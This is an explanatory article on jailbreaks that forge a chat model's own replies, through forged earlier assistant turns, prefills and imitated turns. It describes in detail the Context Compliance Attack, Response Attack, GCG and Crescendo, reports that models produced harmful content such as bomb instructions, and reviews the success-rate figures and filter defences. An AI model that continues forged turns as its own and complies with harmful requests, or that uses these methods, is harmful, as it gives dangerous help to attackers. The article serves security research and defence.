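# Assistant-turn injection: jailbreaks that forge a chat model's own replies

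## How a chat model reads a conversation and who can write in it

In assistant-turn injection, an attacker writes text into a conversation with an AI chat model so that it looks like the model's own words. In the forged text, the model has typically already agreed to something or begun it, and the real model carries on from there. The method is one kind of jailbreak, an input that gets a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Models refuse because of safety training, in which a company teaches a model how to respond to harmful requests. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) explains that this training often makes the first words of a refusal very probable directly after a harmful request.

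To see how an attacker can supply the model's side of a conversation, it helps to start with what the model receives as input.

### From labeled messages to one text

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the software for running them, explains that chat models work the same way. Developers train a base model on a very large body of text, then train it further on text laid out as messages. The chat is a sequence of tokens, and the reply is the tokens the model adds to the end.

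The structure comes from role labels. An application keeps a conversation as a list of messages, and the label on each message tells the model whether the text comes from the system (standing instructions, usually from the developer), the user, the assistant or a tool such as a web browser. A user turn is a message with the user label. An assistant turn is a message with the assistant label, whoever wrote it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, spell out what the labels should convey. User text comes from outside, may be hostile and needs a response. Assistant text is the model's own output, which it can trust and continue. Tool text is outside material that the model should use but never obey. (In practice, they argue, models often go by how a text sounds, hence the "role confusion" of the title.)

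A chat template turns the list into the single text that the model reads. In a harmless conversation adapted from *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a user asks the model to choose between indie games and blockbuster games, the model picks indie games, and the user asks for one final answer. The template puts each message between a marker that opens a user or assistant turn and a marker that closes it. It then ends the text with another marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model continues from there.

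Without the last marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, according to Hugging Face's guide. The exact markers vary between models, even those built from the same base, and a model performs much worse with the wrong ones.

The finished text doesn't record who wrote the answer about indie games. If someone changes "indie" to "blockbuster" before the template runs, the result is a correctly formatted conversation in which the assistant's reply favors blockbusters. That sentence is marked as the model's reply only because the software, or the person controlling it, added the assistant label.

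We can write a conversation as u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, uₙ, where each u is a user turn and each a is an assistant turn. This leaves out system instructions and tool outputs for now. The model produces the next reply, aₙ, given everything before it. A user-turn attack changes one or more of the u terms. An assistant-turn attack changes one of the earlier replies, a₁ to aₙ₋₁, or fixes the opening of aₙ. In the games example n is 2, so an assistant-turn attack could change a₁ or fix the opening of a₂.

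### Who holds the record

Many interfaces are stateless, meaning they don't store the conversation, so the client (the program on the sender's side) resends the whole history with each request. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* attributes this design to scalability, since a provider that keeps no record has less to manage as traffic grows. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". Its example is a knock-knock joke in which the developer sends the assistant's line, "Who's there?", along with the user's lines. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer guide to the Claude models, says developers can include earlier assistant messages that they wrote themselves. Google's documentation for its Gemini models shows an app starting a chat with a ready-made history that includes a turn from the model.

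A sender can therefore reword a reply, delete a refusal or add an exchange that never took place. Attackers abuse this ability, but most reasons for using it are ordinary. In *Please bring back the Edit function in the playground*, a post on Google's developer forum, the user michox described editing the model's replies in Google AI Studio, a web page for trying out models, to keep the model to a response format and to write sample conversations.

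OpenAI and Anthropic also offer to keep the conversation on their own servers, but developers can decline. Many current models reason in text before they answer, and OpenAI's interface can carry that reasoning from one turn to the next. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, its newer Responses interface drops the stored reasoning once someone edits the earlier history, starting with the GPT-6.2 models, and answers may get worse as a result. This matters to a developer partway through a long task, but not to an attacker who writes a short history from scratch and so has no stored reasoning to lose.

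How much of a conversation's history a person can rewrite depends on how they reach the model. In consumer chat products such as ChatGPT and Copilot, the user sends new messages and the company's servers keep the history, so Microsoft considers both products not susceptible to the forged-history attack it describes. But the same model may also be sold through a developer interface, where it receives whatever history the developer sends. Some consumer apps for chatting with characters also let users edit the character's replies.

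Developer interfaces generally let the sender supply complete earlier replies from the model, but they differ on whether the sender can also write the start of the next one. Anthropic allows this on Claude 4.5 and earlier models that it has not retired, and returns an error on all later models. Google returns an error on Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon and several models of the 3.x Flash line if the last turn in the request is the model's. The provider can also screen inputs and outputs with separate filters.

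These restrictions don't apply to someone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public. That person controls the template, the markers and every token of the input. As Struppek and colleagues note, anyone running the model locally can also disable the filters around it, so most of the protection has to come from the model's own training.

| What the sender can write or change | Consumer chat product | Developer interface | Open-weight model |
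|---|---|---|---|
| Their own messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Complete earlier replies | Usually not | Usually | Yes |
| The start of the next reply | Usually not | On some models | Yes |
| The chat template and its markers | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Input and output filters | No | Usually not | Yes |

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can see and change. A result about assistant-turn injection means little without one, because an attack that works every time on an open-weight model may be impossible to send to a consumer product.

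### Three places to plant the text

A forged reply is a complete earlier assistant turn that the model did not write. It replaces or adds one of the terms a₁ to aₙ₋₁, which requires an interface that accepts the conversation history from the sender. A closing marker, a new user message and the opening of a new assistant turn follow the planted text, so the model writes its next reply from the first word. In the games example, Wang and colleagues insert a reply that favors blockbusters, then send a fixed message asking for one final answer. The model can still depart from the forged answer, and in the sample they print, Claude Opus 4.5 goes back to indie games.

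A prefill is text that the sender supplies as the beginning of aₙ itself. Nothing comes after it, neither a closing marker nor a user message, and the model's first token has to continue a sentence that someone else started. In the version Wang and colleagues tested, the planted text is roughly the first 25 words of an answer, cut off mid-sentence. Struppek and colleagues put the mechanism formally. Normally a model draws the first token of its reply from a distribution that depends only on the request x. In a prefill attack, the attacker fixes the first k tokens, y₁ to yₖ, and the model draws the next one from

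P(yₖ₊₁ | x, y₁, …, yₖ).

The model never gets to choose the first k tokens, which is where safety training has made a refusal most likely.

Prefilling needs either an open-weight model or a provider that accepts an unfinished assistant turn at the end of a request. For open-weight models, one setting in Hugging Face's software removes the closing marker from the last message, so the model continues that message. Like history editing, prefilling is a standard tool with ordinary uses. In Anthropic's example, the prefill for a multiple-choice question about the Latin word for ant stops just before the letter of the answer, so the model returns only that letter.

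If a model reasons before answering, a prefill can go in either the reasoning or the visible answer, since both are part of the current reply. Hugging Face notes that a prefill in the visible answer closes the reasoning section before the model has produced anything, so the model can't continue reasoning there. A prefill in the reasoning section leaves it open, and the model continues from the planted text to its own conclusion. Wang and colleagues count tampering with reasoning as a separate form, though it is still a prefill in terms of position.

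The remaining form, the imitated turn, requires the least access. The attacker puts text that resembles the model's own words inside a user message or a tool output. Anyone who can type a message can try it, and if the target is an agent that browses the web, anyone who can publish a page the agent will open can try it too. The template still labels the text as user or tool content, and the rest of that message and its closing marker come before the model's new reply. In the notation above, an imitated turn in a user message strictly changes a u term, but it belongs with the assistant-turn attacks because it depends on the model treating the text as something it wrote.

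### What an attack success rate counts

Studies usually summarize an attack by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer under a stated rule for counting attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that the name is misleading because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed. Researchers usually report the share of goals the attacker reached, possibly after many tries at each.

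Suppose that each attempt succeeds 20% of the time, independently of the others. With one attempt per request, the attack success rate is 20%. If researchers instead make five attempts per request and count the request as a success when any of them works, the attacker fails only when all five fail, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The attack success rate is then about 67%, even though the model and the attack are the same. In general, with a success probability p per attempt and K attempts, the rate is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

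That calculation also assumes that every request is equally easy, but real sets of requests are uneven. If half of the requests succeed 40% of the time and the other half never do, a single attempt still succeeds 20% of the time on average, but "any of five" gives 46%. If a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, extra attempts leave the rate at 20%. So a reader can't convert a single-attempt figure into an any-of-five figure without knowing how success varies across requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in experiments on two Llama 2 chat models. As they increased the randomness of the models' token choices, the single-attempt rate stayed near 20% over most of the range, while the rate for any of 49 attempts climbed. More requests had moved from practically no chance of success to a small one, which adds up to a much larger chance over 49 attempts.

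A person or another model also has to judge which answers are harmful, and the judge's mistakes can distort a comparison between systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks actually succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, their expected measured attack success rates are 60% and 46%.

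In its test of forged replies, Microsoft made up to five tries at each of 11 tasks, counted a task as a success if any try worked, and checked the outputs manually. Struppek and colleagues also count a prefill strategy as successful if any of its five variants works. They tested 23 strategies and report a second figure that counts a request if any strategy works, which gives the attacker 115 attempts. Under that rule, a request with a 1% chance per independent attempt would succeed 69% of the time. They therefore ran a matching baseline, sending each harmful request 115 times with no prefill. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests in that baseline. If a prefill attack on that model had a 90% success rate under the same rule, most of that rate would come from the repeated attempts.

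## Why most published attacks change only the user's message

Papers on assistant-turn attacks often begin by saying that few others have studied them. Duan and Qian (2025), in *Trojan Horse Prompting*, write that the "vast majority" of jailbreak research manipulates the user's immediate input. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, likewise say that most research manipulates the user's prompt. Microsoft's paper on forged histories describes earlier methods as carefully crafted prompts or searches for them that take a lot of computation. Struppek and colleagues say that research has concentrated on attacks through the input and changes to a model's parameters, and has neglected prefilling by comparison.

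All four papers present work on the side they call neglected, so their authors had a reason to describe it that way. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had less reason to, because their survey, *Attack and defense techniques in large language models*, covers attacks in general. They conclude that most attacks manipulate prompts. But "prompt" can mean everything the model reads, and the survey divides jailbreaks into manual and automatic ones, not by the turn they edit.

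*JailbreakRadar* (2024) comes closest to a count. It sorts 17 jailbreak methods into six categories, and in five of them the attacker modifies the original harmful question. The sixth leaves the question unchanged, and no category is specifically for edits to the model's turns. But the 17 methods are not a representative sample of the literature, since most were picked from what was open source or available online. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses a taxonomy with figures for how often each mechanism appears in its evidence base, but it groups attacks by how they get past safety controls. The claim therefore rests mainly on researchers' descriptions of their own field. They agree that most published attacks change only the user's message, but none of them gives a percentage.

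Exceptions appeared early. Struppek and colleagues trace prefill attacks on open-weight models to a 2023 paper by Vega and colleagues. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, mention a method that adds invented exchanges between user and model to the conversation history. More recently, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) includes invented user and assistant turns in its working set of jailbreak techniques, as a way to strengthen other attacks.

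### GCG: searching for a user message that produces agreement

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an influential user-turn attack, aims for the same result as a prefill. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) start from a conversation with a system instruction, a user's question and an empty assistant turn, and state that the user controls only the question. Their attack leaves the question intact and adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, after it. The suffix is meant to make the model likely to open its reply by agreeing and restating the request, because a model that starts this way tends to carry on and answer.

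Write x for the request, s for the suffix and y* for the chosen opening. GCG looks for the s that minimizes

L(s) = −log P(y* | x, s).

P(y* | x, s) is the product of the probabilities of the opening's tokens, each given everything before it.

Zou and colleagues aimed at an opening that agrees to the request and restates it. Aiming at one complete answer would be too narrow, because a request has many possible harmful answers, and it would tie the suffix to a single request. If the target were only an agreeable first word, a suffix that told the model to forget the question and tell a joke would also produce it. Requiring the opening to restate the request rules this out.

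The search is hard because tokens are discrete. An attacker can't adjust a word slightly and see whether the result improves, and trying every replacement at every position would take too long. GCG shortlists replacements using the model's gradients, which estimate how the loss responds to small changes in the input. It tests a random selection of them, keeps the best and repeats. Computing the gradients requires access to the model's parameters. Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix over many requests and several open-weight models so that it would work more widely, then tried it on commercial models.

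GCG made Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model, output a target string exactly in 88 of 100 cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt, an earlier search method. The transferred attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% on Claude.

Later measurements of GCG's attack success rate vary widely, even for one model. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) reports 3%, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports 31.8%, and *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) reports 58%. The sets of requests differed, and Chao and colleagues attribute their low figures for GCG partly to harder requests and a stricter judge.

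A prefill supplies y* directly, whereas GCG first has to raise P(y* | x, s). With either method, the model then has to continue in the same direction. Skipping the first step saves a lot of computation. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on a data-center processor to produce a single GCG attack on a 7-billion-parameter model. Coalson and Hong tried both methods on five models, using the first 5 to 25 tokens of GCG's target text as the prefill. Before any extra safety training, the prefills succeeded 49.6% of the time on average, and GCG about 44%.

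What GCG offers in return is portability. Once someone has found a suffix that transfers, anyone can paste it into a chat window.

### Access, benchmarks and interfaces

Consumer chat products usually let people write only their own messages, and this is the situation Zou and colleagues describe. But they ran GCG on open-weight models, whose replies they could have started however they liked. Limited access therefore explains their focus on the user's message only because they chose to study an attacker using a product such as ChatGPT.

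Benchmarks helped to make that choice standard. HarmBench defines an attack as a "test case", an input that the software passes to the model, and its authors say they took this formulation from Zou and colleagues and an earlier paper. Its 18 methods include optimized suffixes, rewritten requests, jailbreaks written by people and altered images, but no prefill or forged reply. JailbreakBench defines the task as finding a prompt P such that

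JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True,

where G is the harmful goal and JUDGE decides whether the model's answer meets it. P can be any sequence of tokens, so on paper it could hold a whole conversation, role markers included. In practice the benchmark's rules forbid attackers to change the system instructions or prefill the reply.

Chao and colleagues also write that they don't restrict submissions to particular threat models, which seems to contradict this rule. Their labels for attacks may explain the apparent contradiction. An attack can be labeled black-box (the attacker sees only the model's outputs), white-box (the attacker sees the model's internals) or transfer (the attacker developed it on another model). None of these labels indicates which turns the attacker can write.

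JailbreakBench's creators almost certainly knew about prefilling attacks when they ruled out prefills. Three of them, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, also wrote a paper that Struppek and colleagues list among earlier work on prefilling. The benchmark's most effective attack on average comes from that paper.

Both benchmarks make it easy to keep changing only the user's message, though they can't have started the practice, because GCG is older than both. Coalson and Hong took five of their six main attacks from HarmBench's code, and all six work through the prompt. The MLCommons benchmark, released in October 2026, also covers only prompt-level, single-turn, black-box attacks.

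Differences between interfaces are also a practical obstacle, mostly for prefills. Li and colleagues chose their six test models primarily because those models accepted prefills. This excluded every OpenAI model after GPT-3.5 Turbo, including GPT-4o, so their results can't be used to rank the major providers' models. Interface differences are less of a problem for forged earlier replies. Microsoft tested its attack on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a single study.

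Some researchers leave the assistant's turn out of their main tests because they consider control over it a separate threat model. Coalson and Hong test prefills only in an appendix, where they call control over the start of the reply "a different threat model". An attacker with this control is stronger in one sense, because they can normally write the user's message too and so can use every user-turn attack. But finding a GCG suffix takes the model's parameters and a lot of computation, whereas a person with no technical skill may be able to prefill a reply by filling in one field of a request, if the developer interface allows it.

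### Crescendo, a boundary case

In some attacks, the attacker writes only the user turns but still depends on what the assistant's turns contain. In Crescendo, which Russinovich and colleagues introduced, the attacker begins with a harmless question related to the real goal. In each later message, the attacker asks for a little more and refers back to something in the model's last answer. In the notation introduced earlier, the attacker writes u₁ to uₙ, and the model itself produces a₁ to aₙ₋₁. Russinovich and colleagues think this works because models follow patterns and attend to recent text, especially text they generated themselves.

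A closer test of the effect used Llama 2 70b and a mild task. The first message asks for a short history of English profanity, the second for the history of one swear word, and the third for a paragraph using that word, which the message calls only "it". The estimate of success was the probability that the reply would begin with a word that typically signals compliance.

| Messages sent | Estimated success of the last one |
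|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First, then second | 99.99% |
| Second, then third | 17.3% |
| First, second, then third | 99.9% |
| First, second, then third with the swear word named | Under 1% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the final message says "it" or names the word. Russinovich and colleagues take this as evidence that an attacker does better to build on the model's output than to state the task. They may be right, but the result also fits a simpler explanation, that safety training makes the model react to explicit terms in the user's message, and "it" is not explicit. The experiment also can't show whether it matters that the earlier text carries the assistant label. Testing that would require moving the same text into a user message and measuring again. The experiment also covers only one task on one model, and uses the first word of the answer as a proxy for the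 whole.

Crescendo also edits the conversation history. When a model refuses, the attacker rewrites the last message and sends it again, which ChatGPT and Gemini allowed. An automated version of the attack deletes the refused question from the target's history. Both methods also remove the refusal, so the model continues from a history in which every assistant turn is genuine but none is a refusal.

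The automated version uses GPT-4 to write the questions. Russinovich and colleagues ran it ten times on each of 50 harmful requests. Against GPT-4, it succeeded in 56.2% of runs and at least once for 98% of the requests. Against Gemini Pro, it succeeded in 82.6% of runs and at least once for every request.

According to the Crescendo paper, all benchmarks at the time tested only single-turn attacks. The paper also explains that a multi-turn benchmark is hard to build because each new message depends on the model's last reply, so nobody can write the messages in advance. A forged history removes this difficulty because the attacker writes both sides and can store the result as fixed text. The attacker also doesn't have to steer a real conversation. A year after Crescendo, Russinovich and Salem of Microsoft published an attack that uses a forged history.

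### Whether the focus is justified

For a company that offers only a chat window, user-turn tests cover most of what its customers can do. They are also relevant to every other kind of access, since developers and people running open-weight models write user messages too. Providers have to accept user messages, but they can refuse prefills, as Anthropic and Google already do on their newest models. If researchers could study only one part of the conversation, the user's message would be a sensible choice.

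But what most people can do is a poor guide to what attackers will do, because someone refused harmful help in a chat window can open a developer account or download an open-weight model. Duan and Qian call developer access a "highly realistic" assumption, which seems fair given that providers sell it to the public. Struppek and colleagues add that open-weight models have narrowed the gap with closed ones, which makes the weaknesses of open-weight models more serious in practice.

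Focusing on single user messages can also make a defense look better than it is. Circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts the internal states behind harmful output, cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%. But *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks on a model with this defense were scored as successes. The gap is wide, though the exact figure is uncertain because a second model did the scoring and didn't always apply the researchers' definition of success.

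Coalson and Hong found an even wider gap between attacks on the user's message and attacks on the reply. Their defense reduced the average success rate of six prompt-based attacks on Llama 3 8B to 0.5%. When they prefilled the defended model's replies, it gave harmful answers to 83.5–87.5% of requests.

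## Forged earlier replies

The simplest forged history contains a single invented exchange. Suppose a publisher runs an assistant for readers of mystery novels and has instructed it never to give away an ending. An attacker who can write the conversation history starts with an ordinary question about one of the novels, then adds a reply labeled as the assistant's. In that reply, the assistant appears to make a general remark about the plot, offer as much detail as the reader likes, and ask whether to reveal the murderer. The last message is the user's "Yes, please". If the attack works, the model names the murderer.

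In the notation introduced earlier, the attacker has written u₁, a₁ and u₂, and the model produces a₂. The request to identify the murderer appears only in a₁, as an offer, and not in either user message. A filter on the last user message alone therefore checks only "Yes, please". A filter on the whole history could still detect the offer, and a filter on the output could detect the answer.

Microsoft published an attack with this structure, the Context Compliance Attack, in March 2025. Its forged reply has three parts: a short statement about the sensitive subject, a sign that the assistant is willing to say more, and a yes-or-no question offering the specific content the attacker wants. The attacker doesn't have to optimize anything or react to what the model writes. Microsoft has also added the attack to PyRIT, its open-source toolkit for testing AI systems, where it runs faster than the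 multi-turn attacks because it sends the target only one request.

### The Context Compliance Attack on 18 models

Microsoft tested the attack on 18 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two Gemini models and open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Yi families. It used 11 tasks, ranging from instructions for making a pipe bomb to a profane rant about inflation, and tried each up to five times. Nearly all the models were vulnerable, and most tasks succeeded on the first try. An explicit sex scene was the hardest output to get, taking up to five tries on some models.

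The two Llama 2 models received the same kind of forged history as the others but refused every task. Microsoft doesn't explain why. Other jailbreaks can work on Llama 2, as GCG has on the smaller model in several studies. An interface that accepts the history from the sender makes the forgery possible, but the model's training seems to determine whether it succeeds. Microsoft's proposed remedies, signing the history or keeping it on the provider's servers, address only the interface.

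The test has no baseline, because Microsoft doesn't report how the models responded to the same 11 requests without a forged reply. One would expect them to refuse requests for a pipe bomb or a ricin recipe, so the forged reply probably explains much of the success there. But the list also includes the rant about inflation and a story in which one man cuts another with a blade during a fight, which many models may write when simply asked. Counting any success in five tries also makes success by chance more likely. The results show that these models could produce harmful answers after a forged reply, but not how much difference the forged reply made.

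The models are also old. The newest are from early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them, some of them several times.

Microsoft also observed that a model that had given restricted information on one topic often became more willing to discuss related ones, but it gives no figures. If the observation is right, the attacker may need to forge a reply only once, because the model itself wrote the harmful a₂ and the attacker can build on it as in Crescendo.

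### What else a forged reply can contain

In the Context Compliance Attack, the forged reply is mostly an offer. The Dialogue Injection Attack, also from 2025, likewise plants agreement in an earlier turn. *Response Attack* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead plants some of the harmful material itself. An auxiliary model that doesn't refuse requests rewrites the harmful request in milder, more legitimate-sounding terms (u₁), answers the rewritten version (a₁), and then writes a follow-up (u₂).

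The attack has two variants. In direct response injection, the forged reply is a full answer, and the follow-up asks for something beyond it, such as a different way to reach the same goal. In scaffolding response injection, the forged reply is an outline, and the follow-up asks the model to fill in the details. With the mystery novels, the forged reply in the direct variant would give away one ending, and the user would ask for another. In the scaffolding variant, it would list the scenes of the last chapter without naming anyone, and the user would ask for the names.

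A success with the outline variant is more worrying, because the attacker may not know the details and relies on the model to supply them. The direct variant requires the attacker to already have one complete answer.

It is harder to tell whether the direct variant gives an attacker anything new. Miao and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with the forged replies using BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. For sequences of up to four words, the scores were only 0.11 for the direct variant and 0.08 for the outline. But they acknowledge that a model that paraphrased the forged reply would also get a low score. Their judge assessed whether answers were harmful and relevant, but not whether they added anything to what the attacker had supplied.

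A forged reply can also contain the attacker's instruction. In Duan and Qian's formal description, the attacker adds a harmful message to the history under the model's role, and a harmless user message then triggers the next reply. They suggest that this works because safety training concentrates on what users write. They attacked a preview version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that generates images, using Google's ordinary developer interface.

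The abstract of their paper reports a significantly higher success rate than attacks on the user's message achieve, but the July 2025 version contains no success rates. Its results section has a few sample images, the promised ablation studies are missing, and the discussion and conclusion section contains only the words "Work in progress". The samples suggest that the attack can work on an image model, but they don't show how often, or whether a plain request would have produced similar images.

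### How much the forged reply contributes

*Response Attack* has far more data. Miao and colleagues tested both variants on eight models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B, using requests from HarmBench. They allowed up to three forged dialogues per request. GPT-4o judged the answers, and only those given the maximum harm score of 5 counted as successes.

On average, the direct variant succeeded on 94.8% of requests and the outline variant on 89.1%. The best of the seven other attacks compared was ActorAttack, which leads a model toward the goal through a real conversation, at 82.8%. Crescendo averaged 61.3% and GCG 21.3%, though Miao and colleagues report results for these two on only three of the eight models. Some of the figures for other attacks also come from an earlier paper, so small differences in the ranking don't mean much.

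These rates are for the whole attack, including the milder wording and the follow-up. To see what each part contributes, Miao and colleagues tested versions with one part missing or changed, this time with a single dialogue per request. In the table, "mild" means the rewritten request and "blunt" means the original.

| What the model received | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Mild question, full forged answer, follow-up | 78.7% |
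| Full forged answer to the mild question, follow-up, no opening question | 75.6% |
| Mild question, forged outline, follow-up | 73.3% |
| Full forged answer to the blunt question, follow-up, no opening question | 60.6% |
| Blunt question, full forged answer, follow-up | 57.2% |
| Mild question alone | 48.5% |
| Mild question, one sentence of agreement, follow-up | 40.5% |
| Blunt question, forged outline, follow-up | 29.9% |

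The mild question alone got a harmful answer for almost half of the requests. Adding a full forged answer and a follow-up raised that rate by about 30 percentage points, and adding a forged outline and a follow-up raised it by about 25. No version used the follow-up without a forged reply, so these gains can only be attributed to the combination. The gains varied a lot by model. With the full forged answer, the gain was 46 points on Gemini 2.0 Flash but only 14 on QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model that answered 68% of the mild questions without either addition.

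When the forged reply was one sentence of agreement instead of a full answer, the success rate was 40.5%, lower than for the mild question alone. Miao and colleagues conclude that a forged reply needs substance. That may be right, but the follow-up asked for an alternative to an answer that wasn't there, which could explain part of the drop. The result may not apply to the Context Compliance Attack. Its forged reply also has little content, but it makes a specific offer, which the user's last message accepts.

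The milder wording seems to help mainly by changing what the forged reply contains. Removing the opening question made little difference on average. The attack's success rate went from 78.7% to 75.6% with the mild version and from 57.2% to 60.6% with the blunt one. The success rate dropped when the auxiliary model answered the blunt question, which led to more overtly harmful forged replies. On GPT-4.1, however, the attack succeeded 20% of the time with the blunt question in the history and 50.5% without it. A harmful user message can apparently still trigger a refusal on that model, even after a forged reply that complies with it.

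Miao and colleagues attribute the attack's success mainly to the forged reply, because the blunt question with a full forged answer succeeded more often (57.2%) than the mild question alone (48.5%). The outline variant is evidence against this, since it succeeded only 29.9% of the time with the blunt question. The ablation also doesn't test the blunt question alone, which would be a useful comparison.

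### Whether the assistant label matters

A forged reply might work because the model treats it as its own, or because it adds useful material to the conversation, whoever seems to have written it. Researchers can test this by moving the same text into a user message. Miao and colleagues put the mild question, the full forged answer and the follow-up into one user message and got an average success rate of about 75%, with or without role names before each part. Using separate turns raised the average by only about 4 points. It raised the rate by 10 to 13 points on GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, but did not raise it on GPT-4.1 or QwQ-32B.

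Two later studies found a much larger difference. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) used one model to write invented dialogues and another to score the answers they produced. The scores guided the next round of writing, with up to 100 attempts per request. The researchers then sent the content of the resulting attacks to four open-weight models in different formats. *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure* (Zhou, Zare Zade and Zhu, 2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models with histories of 4, 8 or 16 invented exchanges in which the model reasons its way to a harmful answer and gives it.

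| Study and what counts as a success | Text in separate turns | Same text in one user message |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues: maximum harm score | 78.7% | 74.6–74.8% |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues: nearly complete or complete harmful answer | 97.5% | 73.5% |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues: maximum harm score | 90.0% | 29.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues: unsafe answer after 16 exchanges | 81.1% | 29.1% |

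Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues take their result as proof that the conversational structure itself strengthens the attack. However, the comparison favors separate turns, because the search had selected dialogues that worked in that format. A fairer test would also search for the best single message, with the same number of attempts. Their dialogues also typically begin with a system message written by the attacker. Putting everything into a user message removes the system label along with the assistant labels, so the difference can't be attributed to forged replies alone.

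Zhou and colleagues found that forged answers raised the average rate of unsafe answers across the four models only when the forged turns included reasoning. With no forged history, the models gave unsafe answers to 23% of harmful requests on average. Forged answers without reasoning lowered this to 4.6% with 4 exchanges, 13.6% with 8 and 17.5% with 16. When the forged turns also contained reasoning, the rates were 39.3%, 69.3% and 81.1%. On GPT-oss-20B, OpenAI's smaller open-weight reasoning model, forged answers alone never produced an unsafe answer, while 16 exchanges with reasoning produced one for 78.75% of requests.

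Zhou and colleagues suggest that forged harmful answers can make a reasoning model safer because the model begins reasoning toward a harmful answer and then corrects itself. Their results on one 8-billion-parameter model fit this explanation: 16 forged answers raised the share of unsafe reasoning from 85% to 95% but cut the share of unsafe final answers from 41% to 27%. Another possibility is that a history full of blatantly harmful answers makes the model more cautious, which would fit the weaker results for blunt forged replies in *Response Attack*.

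The invented exchanges also work differently from the forged replies described so far. They answer other harmful requests and serve as examples to imitate, so they don't give the model an offer to follow through on or an outline to complete. The finding is a reason not to assume that all harmful text under the assistant label weakens a model, but it doesn't contradict the results for a single forged reply on the same subject.

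Forged refusals made the models refuse more often. Zhou and colleagues gave the models histories in which the assistant had turned down harmless requests, then made another harmless request. The average refusal rate rose from 17.5% to 32.3% after four such exchanges, and to 41.1% when the forged turns included reasoning.

Few people can use the strongest version of this attack on a commercial model. It requires an interface that accepts reasoning as part of earlier assistant turns, and Zhou and colleagues note that standard developer interfaces may filter it out. People running open-weight models don't face this restriction.

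### What filters catch

The follow-ups in *Response Attack* usually refer to the subject, so a filter has more to detect than in "Yes, please". Miao and colleagues applied OpenAI's moderation tool to the last user message only, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to the whole dialogue. On GPT-4o, the success rate of the direct variant fell from 94.5% to 53.5% with the moderation tool and to 48% with Llama Guard. Results on Llama 3 8B were similar.

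The two filters are different classifiers, and Miao and colleagues caution that they didn't compare them under equal conditions, so the gap between them isn't a reliable measure of the benefit of seeing the whole conversation. About half of the attacks got past each filter. The moderation tool would presumably do worse on the Context Compliance Attack, whose last message is just "yes".

Defenses against strange-looking text were less useful. A perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, stopped none of the attacks because forged replies are fluent prose. Rewording the input before passing it to the model lowered the direct variant's success rate on GPT-4o only to 85%.

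### Evidence on newer models

Few tests cover newer models, and no one appears to have published a rerun of the Context Compliance Attack or Response Attack on models released in 2026. Fixed jailbreak templates have become less effective on some leading models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenRT* that such attacks often had success rates below 20% on GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Max, while attacks that adapt to the model's answers could exceed 90% even on advanced models. The Context Compliance Attack uses a fixed pattern, so it may have weakened in the same way, but this is a guess.

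The closest direct evidence comes from Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, who took 40 invented dialogues that had drawn maximum-score answers from gpt-oss-120B, the larger of OpenAI's open-weight models, and sent them unchanged to five commercial models. A "nearly complete" answer is one that a competent person could carry out with modest extra research.

| Model | Nearly complete or complete harmful answer | Complete harmful answer | Outright refusals |
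|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.0% | 27.5% | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 17.5% | 4 of 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% | 22.5% | 2 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% | 26 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 5.0% | 25 of 40 |

The high rates on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash show that invented conversations could still get harmful answers from fairly recent commercial systems, even though nobody had adapted the dialogues to those models. It is unclear how much the forged assistant turns contributed, since the researchers didn't test the commercial models on a version without them.

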